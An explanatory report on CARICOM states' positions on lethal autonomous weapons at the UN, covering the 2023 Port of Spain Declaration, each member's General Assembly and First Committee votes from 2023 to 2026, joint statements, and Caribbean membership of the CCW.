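# CARICOM member states' votes and statements on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

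## What is CARICOM's common position, and where does the UN discuss autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without a human choosing the specific target. For example, soldiers might launch a drone over a stretch of road with a description of a military truck stored in its memory. When its cameras detect a vehicle that fits the description, the drone attacks, although nobody has looked at that vehicle or decided to strike it. *Why have UN efforts to regulate 'killer robots' stalled?* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer republished by Grenada Chronicle, calls the stored description a "target profile". An armed drone with a remote pilot is not an AWS if the pilot picks the target. UN diplomats usually write "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

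The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has 15 full members, 14 of which are sovereign states with seats at the UN. Belize is in Central America, Guyana and Suriname are in South America, and the other eleven are island states: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago. The remaining member, Montserrat, is a British overseas territory, according to the business reference site globalEDGE, and has no UN seat of its own.

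CARICOM cannot vote at the UN because the UN Charter admits only states as members and gives each of them one vote in the General Assembly, where CARICOM is an observer. The 14 governments can make joint statements, and in October 2023 Jamaica's ambassador, Brian Wallace (2023), spoke for all of them in *First Committee General Debate*. But each government casts its own vote, so a common CARICOM position takes effect only when all 14 delegations attend and vote the same way.

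### Majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes every UN member. The committee debates and votes on the drafts each autumn, and those that pass go to the full Assembly (the plenary) for a final vote some weeks later. A majority is enough at both stages, so no single government can block a resolution. However, these resolutions are recommendations, which can request a report or convene talks but cannot oblige any state to give up a weapon, however large the majority. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

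An older and narrower process takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has a general framework and five protocols on particular types of weapon, and many states would like to add a protocol on AWS. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to delegates in New York, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch counted 128 High Contracting Parties (states that have joined the treaty) and stressed that they include all the major military powers. Only these parties take decisions, but other states may attend and speak as observers. In mid-2023, only four Caribbean states were parties, so most CARICOM members could take part only as observers.

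In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 they gave it the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair from 2024 to 2026, In den Bosch, drafted the elements in successive versions known as the rolling text. They follow a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This included systems whose operator had set the target's parameters beforehand and systems whose user meant only to damage objects.

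The group worked by consensus, as the parties themselves do, and one determined objector can use that rule in several ways. The simplest is to object to procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of the parties' annual meeting only if the others accepted limits on observers, so the whole meeting had to proceed informally. An objector can also demand changes to the text in return for its consent. The GGE adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, but *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others first insisted on cuts, which removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability.

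The difference between the two voting rules was clearest that November. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 High Contracting Parties, about 55 per cent of the membership, wanted to start negotiating a treaty. That share would have been enough in the General Assembly. At the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, however, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner.

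Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations. In den Bosch told the New York delegates that he would rather have a slower agreement that everyone supports than a quick one with little backing from military powers. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate said that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the open issues, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law already covers AWS, that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that taking the matter to other forums would be counterproductive. As long as Russia holds that view, more time in Geneva is unlikely to produce a binding protocol.

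The UN General Assembly has supported the GGE's work rather than competing with it. In resolution 79/62, it encouraged all member states to take part in that work, as observers if necessary, and to join the CCW.

### Why Caribbean governments took up the issue

CARICOM's own initiative began in Trinidad and Tobago, which hosted a regional workshop in July 2023 to persuade more Caribbean states to join the CCW. At the workshop, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, the head of CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS), complained that the region's views were "not part of the conversation" in Geneva (Trinidad and Tobago Newsday, *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*).

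Two months later, on 5 and 6 September, IMPACS held a conference in Port of Spain on the human impacts of autonomous weapons. Its partners were the Office of the Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist peace organisation which published its own account, *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons*. According to a CARICOM press release, the conference was attended by government representatives of member states, diplomats from their UN missions, regional bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice, academics, and officials from observer countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN was among the opening speakers. The release does not list the national delegations, so it doesn't show whether all 14 governments were represented.

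Caribbean officials based their case mainly on crime. TTT's *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region* reports that Trinidad and Tobago's national security minister, Fitzgerald Hinds, spoke of the "inherent danger" of such weapons in the wrong hands, and that Jones expected them to change how the region polices communities and secures borders. This concern grew out of long experience with guns. In April 2023 the region's leaders protested against the illegal export of firearms from the United States in CARICOM's *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (2023). Wallace later told the First Committee that CARICOM states do not make or export conventional weapons, or import them in quantity, yet have to divert money from development to cope with the illegal trade.

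Officials inferred that autonomous weapons would reach local gangs from foreign manufacturers in the same way. The inference is reasonable but rests on analogy. CARICOM's release raises proliferation to criminal groups as a future question and cites no case of a Caribbean gang using an autonomous weapon.

Other arguments resembled those made in Geneva. At the July workshop, Attorney General Reginald Armour described a weapon closing in on its target when a child runs into its path and no human can stop the weapon. At the September conference, Barbados acknowledged that autonomous weapons might bring significant military advantage but feared the loss of human control over critical decisions, according to *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”* (Richards, 2023), an article produced in a media project with Soka Gakkai International. Belize supported a regional declaration and urged its neighbours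 to continue discussions that could lead to treaty negotiations.

Sir Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States and to the Organization of American States, went furthest. He addressed the conference on its first day and published a shortened version, *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, in which he speaks only for himself. He asks readers to imagine a drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill one chosen person undetected. Drug traffickers could use such a device against judges, police officers or politicians, he argues, and power stations, ports and water supplies would also be exposed. Caribbean states are poorly placed to keep the weapons out because small, high-tech devices are hard to intercept along open sea borders. Meeting the threat after it arrived would require overhauled police forces, counter-terrorism units and better intelligence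 networks, which Sanders thinks the region could not afford.

From this Sanders concludes that the Caribbean should not wait for a global agreement, which the larger powers were resisting. He made four proposals:

- laws that ban the import of autonomous weapons;
- heavy fines and long prison sentences for anyone who breaks them;
- still heavier penalties for using such a weapon;
- a call for a binding treaty in every Caribbean leader's speech to the General Assembly that autumn.

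The argument about cost and geography is the most persuasive part, since it holds even if the danger is some years away. An import ban is harder to defend as a practical remedy. Sophie Orr (2023), the ICRC's regional director, pointed out in *Regulating autonomous weapons*, her speech to the same conference, that a software update alone might make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. Customs officers who inspected the weapon before the update would find nothing illegal under the ban. Another statute may also do little to deter gangs that already ignore the gun laws. A treaty would not bind gangs directly, but it might reduce the number of autonomous weapons that states make and lose track of.

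### The declaration of 6 September 2023

On its second day the conference adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems, which is on the conference website. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes the states' main commitment, which is to work towards an international legally binding instrument. The instrument would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable AWS "capable of using force without meaningful human control". It would also prohibit AWS "designed or employed to apply force against persons", even if their users could predict what they would do, and would regulate all other AWS.

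This is the two-tier approach, in nearly the form that Orr recommended to the conference. Orr was more specific about regulation, saying that the ICRC wanted states to use the remaining systems only against military objects such as tanks and missiles, in places without civilians, within limits on area, duration and scale, and under human supervision. The passages that Stop Killer Robots quotes don't list such restrictions. They also don't define meaningful human control, the standard for how far a person must understand and direct a weapon's use of force, although the states called it indispensable. Governments that agree on the Declaration could still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets that standard.

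The position is distinctively Caribbean in what the states wanted a treaty to take into account, namely the diversion of weapons to armed groups and terrorists, and "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". They also warned of discrimination by race, nationality, religion and other characteristics. Richards lists further undertakings, including keeping a unified stance in all relevant forums and working with IMPACS on an agreed position. The states also asked international organisations, donors and companies for money and technical help so that CARICOM members could participate meaningfully in the negotiations.

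The Declaration encourages engagement "within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums". This preference reflects how few CARICOM members belong to the CCW, but also the CCW's focus on armed conflict and the international humanitarian law that governs it. That law does not usually cover a police force that flies an autonomous drone over a city, or a gang that uses one to attack a judge. The GGE's final report of 2026 made this problem worse because, according to Human Rights Watch, the last round of changes narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law alone.

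The Declaration has modest formal standing. Richards writes that "conference delegates" adopted it, while Wallace told the First Committee a month later that "States" had. Both can be true if the delegates acted for their governments. Neither man mentions the heads of government in connection with it, although they set the Community's policies at their twice-yearly meetings, according to CARICOM's *Member States and Associate Members*. By contrast, the April declaration on crime opens with the words "We the Heads of Government", and Wallace credited it to them. It is unclear whether the leaders endorsed the Declaration on AWS at a later meeting.

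The Declaration is a political commitment to pursue a treaty. It does not legally bind the members, and any change to national law needs a separate decision. Armour, for example, planned to recommend legislation to Trinidad and Tobago's cabinet, and said that work would follow only if his colleagues accepted the recommendation.

Wallace's statement is better evidence of a common position than the conference, because he explicitly spoke for all 14 members. He announced that they had joined the effort to negotiate a binding instrument against "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems. He called in general terms for prohibitions and regulations, but did not mention the proposed ban on weapons that target people. When the members promised a unified stance at the conference, the General Assembly had not yet adopted any resolution on autonomous weapons.

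## How did each CARICOM state vote on the General Assembly resolutions?

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, one each December from 2023 to 2025, and a fourth text passed the First Committee in October 2026. No CARICOM member voted against a resolution or abstained in the three plenary votes. Only six members appear to have voted for all three: Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. The other eight each missed at least one vote, and Dominica missed all three.

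UN roll calls list a state that casts no vote as "non-voting", which differs from abstaining because a delegation has to choose to abstain. The official plenary roll calls, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), establish how each state voted on the first two resolutions.

The evidence for 2025 is less direct. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists all 13 states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and none belongs to CARICOM. An unofficial list of the yes votes includes ten CARICOM members but not Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, or Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. If that list is complete, those four did not vote.

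The table also gives the First Committee's vote of 1 November 2023, on the text that became resolution 78/241. The bottom row gives the totals for all UN members, in the order yes, no, abstaining.

| State | Committee, 1 Nov 2023 | 78/241, 22 Dec 2023 | 79/62, 2 Dec 2024 | 80/57, 1 Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Not voting | Not voting | Yes | Yes |
| Bahamas | Yes | Not voting | Yes | Yes |
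| Barbados | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not voting |
| Belize | Yes | Not voting | Yes | Yes |
| Dominica | Not voting | Not voting | Not voting | Probably not voting |
| Grenada | Not voting | Yes | Yes | Probably not voting |
| Guyana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haiti | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jamaica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | Yes | Not voting | Yes | Yes |
| Saint Lucia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
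| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not voting |
| Suriname | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **CARICOM yes votes** | **11** | **9** | **13** | **10** |
| **All UN members** | **164-5-8** | **152-4-11** | **166-3-15** | **164-6-7** |

### What a yes vote meant

None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations. Resolution 78/241, which Austria had submitted in draft, asked the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. Governments with opposite views on a treaty supported that request, and the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records their explanations. The United States voted yes although it believed that "the time is not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument", and its delegate rejected any process parallel to the CCW. Argentina also voted yes, and its delegate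 recalled that Argentina had proposed a binding protocol to the CCW.

Resolution 79/62 went further on procedure by creating a new forum for discussion under UN auspices, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The talks would take place in New York and include all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). This was a practical gain for CARICOM because most of its members could attend the Geneva talks only as observers. The Assembly also expressed a concern close to the region's worry about gangs, that the weapons might spread to unauthorised recipients such as non-state actors, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The United States voted yes again.

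In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This time the United States voted no, together with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Stop Killer Robots complained that the text still did not launch treaty negotiations.

Because the 2025 resolution mentions negotiations, a yes vote that year is somewhat better evidence of support for a treaty than a yes vote in either earlier year. But the Assembly did not say that the instrument should be binding, so a government that wanted only a political declaration could have voted for the resolution. The CARICOM votes are consistent with the position the region took in Port of Spain, but the votes alone would not be enough to establish that position.

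### Absence or policy?

CARICOM members cast 32 of their 42 possible plenary votes on the three resolutions, and all 32 were yes votes. The ten missing votes could reflect quiet dissent or absence, though for 2023 the evidence points clearly to absence.

In 2023, the committee and the plenary voted on the same text seven weeks apart. The Bahamas, Belize, and Saint Kitts and Nevis voted yes in committee in November, cast no vote in the plenary in December, and voted yes on the next two resolutions. Grenada missed the committee vote but voted yes in the plenary. Neither pattern probably reflects a change of policy.

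The number of yes votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary. Thirteen states that had voted yes in committee, including the three from CARICOM, did not vote in plenary. The Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in committee, voted yes. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, which shows that a government with second thoughts could put them on the record by abstaining.

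In December 2023, 26 states did not vote in plenary, none of which had opposed the text or abstained on it in committee. A year later, 17 of the 26 voted yes on resolution 79/62, Fiji abstained, and the other eight, including Dominica, again did not vote. In total, nine states did not vote in 2024 and 16 did not vote in 2025. The date may have contributed to the higher number in 2023, since that vote took place on the last Friday before Christmas, while the later votes fell on the first or second day of December.

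In December 2023, five of the 14 CARICOM states in the UN (36 per cent) did not vote, compared with 21 of the other 179 members (12 per cent). The most likely reason is that small missions struggle to cover every meeting, though the roll calls don't record why a state did not vote.

Antigua and Barbuda and Dominica missed both votes in 2023. *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (United Nations, 2023) reports that the committee held 21 recorded votes on conventional weapons on the day it voted on the autonomous weapons text. Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada missed all of them, including the votes on landmines, cluster munitions, ammunition, small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty. An objection to the autonomous weapons text would not explain why they missed the other votes.

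Haiti's case shows that a state can support a resolution without having a recorded vote. Haiti cast no vote in the first part of the meeting and began voting partway through the paragraphs on autonomous weapons. It later told the UN secretariat that it had meant to vote for the earlier drafts on cluster munitions, ammunition and the Arms Trade Treaty. Such corrections appear in the meeting record but do not change the totals. Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada have no such correction next to the autonomous weapons vote, so their intentions that day are unknown.

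#### The later votes

The 2024 committee vote was 161-3-13. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) lists Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada as the states whose yes votes were new in plenary. The yes total also rose by five, to 166, so no state that had voted yes in committee dropped out. If Podar's list is right, the other 12 CARICOM members that voted yes in December had also done so in November, and Dominica had not voted yes then. Grenada may have abstained or missed the committee vote, but absence is more likely given its record in other years.

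In 2025, the First Committee vote was 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Four CARICOM states are missing from the record of the December plenary vote, and votes on other subjects that autumn help to explain why. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how states voted on two drafts about nuclear weapons in the Middle East and one about an arms race in outer space. Dominica and Grenada voted on none of the three, so their absence from the plenary vote on autonomous weapons fits a wider pattern of not voting.

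The absences of Barbados and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines are harder to explain. Barbados voted yes on all three of those drafts and Saint Vincent on the two about the Middle East, so both missions were working that autumn. Their absences were more likely one-offs than attempts to avoid open disagreement with the United States, which had just changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no. The United States also opposed all three of the other drafts, and that had not prevented either state's yes votes. Both had also voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

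Overall attendance on 1 December 2025 does not suggest a boycott either. In plenary, 177 states voted on the autonomous weapons resolution, 177 on a separate resolution about artificial intelligence in the military, and 180 on the outer space resolution.

Dominica is the only member with no known vote on the subject. This is weak evidence of opposition, since Dominica also missed votes on many unrelated weapons. It may also have been unable to vote. The UN Charter suspends the vote of a member that owes two full years of contributions, unless the Assembly makes an exception, and a roll call would list such a state as non-voting too. It is unclear whether this applied to Dominica on any of these dates.

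The sponsorship of the 2025 draft also shows that little can be inferred about a state's position from a missing vote. Sierra Leone, Tonga and Venezuela all sponsored the draft, although none of them had voted on the 2023 resolution in plenary. Venezuela had also missed the 2024 vote.

### Votes on separate paragraphs

Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text. This lets a government support a resolution while objecting to part of it. South Africa, Lesotho, Namibia and Congo did so in the 2023 committee, where they abstained on operative paragraph 2 and then voted for the resolution. (Operative paragraphs contain the Assembly's requests and decisions, and preambular paragraphs give the background and reasons.)

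The committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs, and no CARICOM state voted against any of them or abstained. Ten members voted to keep all 11. Haiti missed the first two votes and voted to keep the other nine paragraphs. Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica and Grenada did not vote.

Two of the disputed paragraphs were relevant to Caribbean interests. Iran objected to the seventh preambular paragraph partly because it acknowledged regional events, which Iran considered out of place in a global document. CARICOM had held one such event, a conference in Port of Spain, eight weeks earlier. Iran also thought the text should not mention human rights, as the sixth preambular paragraph did. Russia voted against both paragraphs. All 11 CARICOM members taking part voted to keep them, rejecting the narrower view that the discussion should stay within the law of armed conflict.

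In 2024 the plenary voted separately on 19 paragraphs of resolution 79/62, ten preambular and nine operative, and kept them all. The United Nations' summary lists the paragraphs but not the vote totals or how each state voted.

In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes, and delegations again voted on 11 paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the totals for that year. Each year's text has its own paragraph numbering, so paragraph 3 in 2023 and paragraph 3 in 2025 are different passages.

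| Paragraph | Committee 2023 | Committee 2025 | Plenary 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | 148-1-12 | 144-1-9 | 146-1-9 |
| Preambular 2 | No separate vote | 140-0-9 | 147-0-9 |
| Preambular 3 | 151-0-11 | 144-0-8 | 150-0-8 |
| Preambular 4 | 149-1-13 | 143-0-8 | 149-0-8 |
| Preambular 6 | 148-5-8 | No separate vote | No separate vote |
| Preambular 7 | 147-4-11 | No separate vote | No separate vote |
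| Preambular 8 | 152-0-12 | 140-2-8 | 145-2-9 |
| Preambular 9 | 152-0-13 | 142-0-8 | 146-0-8 |
| Preambular 10 | No separate vote | 135-3-14 | 140-3-14 |
| Preambular 12 | No separate vote | 137-1-15 | 141-1-15 |
| Operative 1 | 154-0-12 | 142-0-10 | 147-0-10 |
| Operative 2 | 150-0-16 | No separate vote | No separate vote |
| Operative 3 | 152-3-9 | 135-5-13 | 138-5-14 |
| Operative 4 | 154-3-9 | 140-4-8 | 145-4-8 |
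| Whole text | 164-5-8 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |

Individual paragraphs received fewer yes votes than the whole resolution, mostly because some delegations skipped the paragraph votes. Operative paragraph 3 had the fewest yes votes in the 2025 plenary, 26 fewer than the whole resolution. Compared with the vote on the whole resolution, seven more states abstained, one fewer voted no, and 20 more did not vote. The 2025 figures are totals only, so they do not show whether any CARICOM member was among the abstainers.

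### Sponsors

Co-sponsoring a draft, which states usually do before the vote, is a stronger sign of commitment than voting yes. The UN General Assembly's draft of 14 October 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has 21 sponsors. None is a CARICOM member, and Cuba is the only Caribbean island state among them.

The UN General Assembly's library entry for resolution 80/57 is not reliable evidence that Guyana co-sponsored it. The entry names Guyana among 12 "additional sponsors" (states that joined later), but a cataloguer probably attached the sponsors of some other text. The list also includes Russia, which voted against the resolution, and China, which abstained. Four others (Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela) were already original sponsors. The note also cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at the 52nd.

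The 2023 draft, document A/C.1/78/L.56, lists its original sponsors, and the First Committee's online portal lists those that joined later. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 42 co-sponsors of resolution 78/241, and its article on 79/62 counted 27, but neither names them. CARICOM members may have been among them. Some members sponsored other arms control drafts at the time. At the committee's meeting on 1 November 2023, Belize joined the sponsors of the ammunition draft, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined those of the draft on the Arms Trade Treaty.

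### The vote of October 2026

In the First Committee on 29 October 2026, 163 states voted yes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. The total alone does not establish how any of the 14 CARICOM states voted, because the 30 UN members that voted no, abstained or did not vote could include all of them. It is unclear whether the plenary has voted on the text yet. In each of the three previous years, it voted in December.

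## What have CARICOM states said in New York and Geneva?

CARICOM called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the First Committee's general debate in October 2023. It repeated the call in 2025, but in vaguer terms and without mentioning prohibitions. Individual members have said little in their own names, and none replied in time for the Secretary-General's 2024 report on the subject. Only five of the 14 members belong to the CCW, and hardly any Caribbean delegations had attended its Geneva talks on autonomous weapons before mid-2023.

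### CARICOM's joint statements

The First Committee opens each autumn with a general debate and then holds thematic debates on subjects such as conventional weapons. One delegate can read a joint statement for all 14 CARICOM members in either type of debate.

| Debate | Speaking for CARICOM | Autonomous weapons | Call for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2 October 2023 | Jamaica | Discussed | Yes, with prohibitions |
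| Conventional weapons, 23 October 2023 | Jamaica | Not mentioned | No |
| General, October 2024 | Grenada | Not in the UN's summary | Unclear |
| Conventional weapons, October 2024 | Grenada | Not in the UN's summary | Unclear |
| General, 2025 | Unnamed delegate | Discussed | Yes, without prohibitions |
| Disarmament machinery, 2025 | Belize | Mentioned in passing | No |

#### 2023: a treaty that prohibits

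Ambassador Wallace of Jamaica made the first call, for a treaty prohibiting "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems, less than four weeks after the Port of Spain conference. He also warned that the weapons could spread to "criminal groups, gangs and terrorists", and questioned whether existing rules were sufficient. Jones, the head of IMPACS, had raised the same concerns in almost the same words at a workshop in July, according to the Jamaica Observer. This part of Wallace's statement therefore probably came from IMPACS.

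Wallace acknowledged the "important work" done in the CCW but said that a treaty would require a broader and more inclusive discussion. He neither asked states to leave Geneva nor named another forum.

Wallace's remarks on nuclear weapons help to explain this position. He described the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties had twice failed to agree on a text, as paralysed, which in his view made the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons more important. CARICOM members had played a leading role in that treaty, which states negotiated at a UN conference without the nuclear powers. Wallace did not himself compare nuclear weapons with autonomous ones, but CARICOM had already seen that most states could write a treaty without the most heavily armed ones.

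CARICOM does not demand binding law for every kind of weapon. Wallace told the committee that non-binding agreements had been of "tremendous assistance" against the illegal arms trade, so the request for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons was a deliberate choice.

In the speech's list of treaties that CARICOM members had ratified, the letters "CCW" follow the full name of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which diplomats normally shorten to CWC. The abbreviation is not evidence that the members had joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and ten of them had not.

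Three weeks later, Jamaica's delegate spoke for CARICOM in the debate on conventional weapons and did not mention autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023) records a speech about illegal firearms, including untraceable "ghost guns", 3D-printed guns and conversion devices. The delegate said that criminals use illegal firearms in most of the region's homicides.

CARICOM's omission of autonomous weapons reflects its priorities as well as the seven-minute limit for group speakers, since the European Union's delegate covered the subject within the same limit. Eleven CARICOM members voted for the autonomous weapons draft nine days later, so the omission did not mean that CARICOM had dropped its call for a treaty.

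#### 2024: guns and nuclear weapons

Grenada spoke for CARICOM in 2024. Its general debate speech dealt with nuclear arsenals and the treaties that limit them, according to the United Nations' summary, *Present Perilous Moment in World History ‘No Less Decisive Than in 1945’*. In the conventional weapons debate, Grenada's delegate discussed the diversion of small arms to criminals and the risk of 3D-printed guns, according to the United Nations' *Military Application of Emerging Technologies Outpacing Norms Against Misuse*. He wanted national and international standards to stop people from making untraceable or undetectable weapons.

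Neither summary mentions autonomous weapons, but UN press officers reduce each speech to a few sentences and may have left out a repeated call for a treaty. Even if the delegate did not repeat the call, its absence from two speeches would be weak evidence that CARICOM had dropped it. Thirteen members voted for that year's resolution in December.

#### 2025: human control, but no prohibitions

In the 2025 general debate, CARICOM said it "strongly supports" efforts to establish "clear norms and a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems". It was still calling for a treaty, but the context of that call had changed in three ways.

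Most importantly, CARICOM dropped the word "prohibits" from its 2025 statement. It recalled its 2023 Declaration, but described it as affirming that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control and comply with international humanitarian law. Read alone, the 2025 statement would fit a treaty that regulated these weapons without banning any. CARICOM did not withdraw the prohibitions, which are still in the Declaration. But a delegate who relied on this description would not know that the region wanted to ban weapons that target people.

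CARICOM also gave a different reason for its interest. In 2023 Wallace had spoken of gangs and terrorists. In its 2025 statement, CARICOM described the Caribbean as "far from the battlefields where such systems may first be deployed" and based its interest on small states' dependence on a stable legal order. It mentioned gangs only in the passage on small arms. The new argument may persuade more governments because it does not rely on a prediction about Caribbean crime, but it is less distinctive, since almost any small state could make it.

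CARICOM no longer said where states should negotiate. It mentioned neither the CCW nor the General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons, held in May of that year. It welcomed a 2024 resolution on military artificial intelligence and warned that, without specific rules, armed forces were shaping norms on the use of force through their own practice.

Belize spoke for CARICOM in a later debate on the UN bodies that deal with disarmament. In *Disarmament Machinery*, its deputy ambassador, Kenrick Williams, listed "autonomous systems" with artificial intelligence, cyber capabilities and space technology as innovations that should serve peaceful purposes. He did not call for a treaty, but he was speaking about institutions, so the omission is weak evidence of CARICOM's position on one.

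It is unclear whether CARICOM repeated the call in the First Committee in October 2026.

### Statements by individual members

Jamaica delivered the strongest joint statement but was more cautious when it spoke for itself. On 24 October 2024, its delegate Wendi-Ann Williams expressed concern over "the increased use of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (*Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons in the First Committee*). She asked all states to cooperate and to ensure that the use of these weapons complied with international law. She did not ask for new law, so governments that consider existing law sufficient could have accepted her request.

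Jamaica had probably not changed its position. Williams aligned her country with the statement that Indonesia had made for the Non-Aligned Movement, which, according to the UN's summary, welcomed efforts towards "new legally binding provisions". Only one sentence of her speech was about autonomous weapons, and most of it was about guns. The Jamaican authorities had seized 3,495 firearms and 61,000 rounds of ammunition between 2018 and 2022, and she wanted exporting states to do more to stop the flow.

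Guyana also raised the subject, apparently in the autumn of 2025. Tiana Cole reports in *Emerging Technologies Pose New Threats to Global Security, Says Guyana at UN* that the diplomat Neishanta Benn named autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles as severe risks to peace. Benn also called for legally binding frameworks, but she was speaking of disarmament in general and referred to two nuclear treaties. As reported, she did not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

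Trinidad and Tobago made a firmer commitment by sponsoring a resolution. The UN General Assembly library entry for the 2024 draft lists the country among the 16 original sponsors, with Austria, Brazil and Mexico. It was the only CARICOM state in that group. The entry lists Antigua and Barbuda as a later sponsor, which is plausible but less certain because the library's 2025 list appears to contain errors.

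### The 2024 report and the 2025 consultations

The General Assembly gave governments two opportunities to set out their views in more detail. The first was the report it had requested in resolution 78/241. On 1 February 2024, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asked every member state for its views and invited regional organisations to contribute. The General Assembly published the replies that arrived by 25 May.

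Forty-two member states and the State of Palestine sent individual replies, and two groups of states sent joint ones. Neither CARICOM nor any of its 14 members appears among them. UNODA posted late replies on its website, so a Caribbean government may have replied after the deadline.

The gap matters because the report covered questions that CARICOM's short speeches had left open. States disagreed, for example, about what human control requires. Some wanted the people in charge to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, to limit its targets, area and duration of use, and to be able to switch it off. Others doubted that a single standard was appropriate. CARICOM endorsed meaningful human control in 2025 but did not say which of these conditions it would insist on. There was also no Caribbean paper for the report to draw on about how the weapons might affect policing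 and gang violence.

Fiji and Kiribati both replied, although they are small island states outside the CCW, so small size alone does not explain the missing replies. But a written submission takes legal and technical staff time, and CARICOM had asked donors for that kind of help only months earlier.

The second opportunity was the consultations in New York in May 2025, which came close to the inclusive discussion Wallace had requested. On 12 May, Stop Killer Robots (2025) told delegates that the leadership of Global South countries was "especially significant" and praised CARICOM's Declaration alongside those of two other regional conferences. The campaign also repeated one of the region's main arguments, that autonomous weapons would affect law enforcement and border control as well as war.

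Campaigners evidently still valued the Declaration 20 months after its adoption. The campaign's praise does not show that Caribbean delegates took part, though, and it is unclear which CARICOM states attended or spoke.

### Caribbean membership of the CCW

Five CARICOM states are High Contracting Parties. They joined on these dates, according to the treaty record, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*:

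- Jamaica: 25 September 2008
- Antigua and Barbuda: 23 August 2010
- Saint Vincent and the Grenadines: 6 December 2010
- Grenada: 10 December 2014
- Trinidad and Tobago: 29 July 2024

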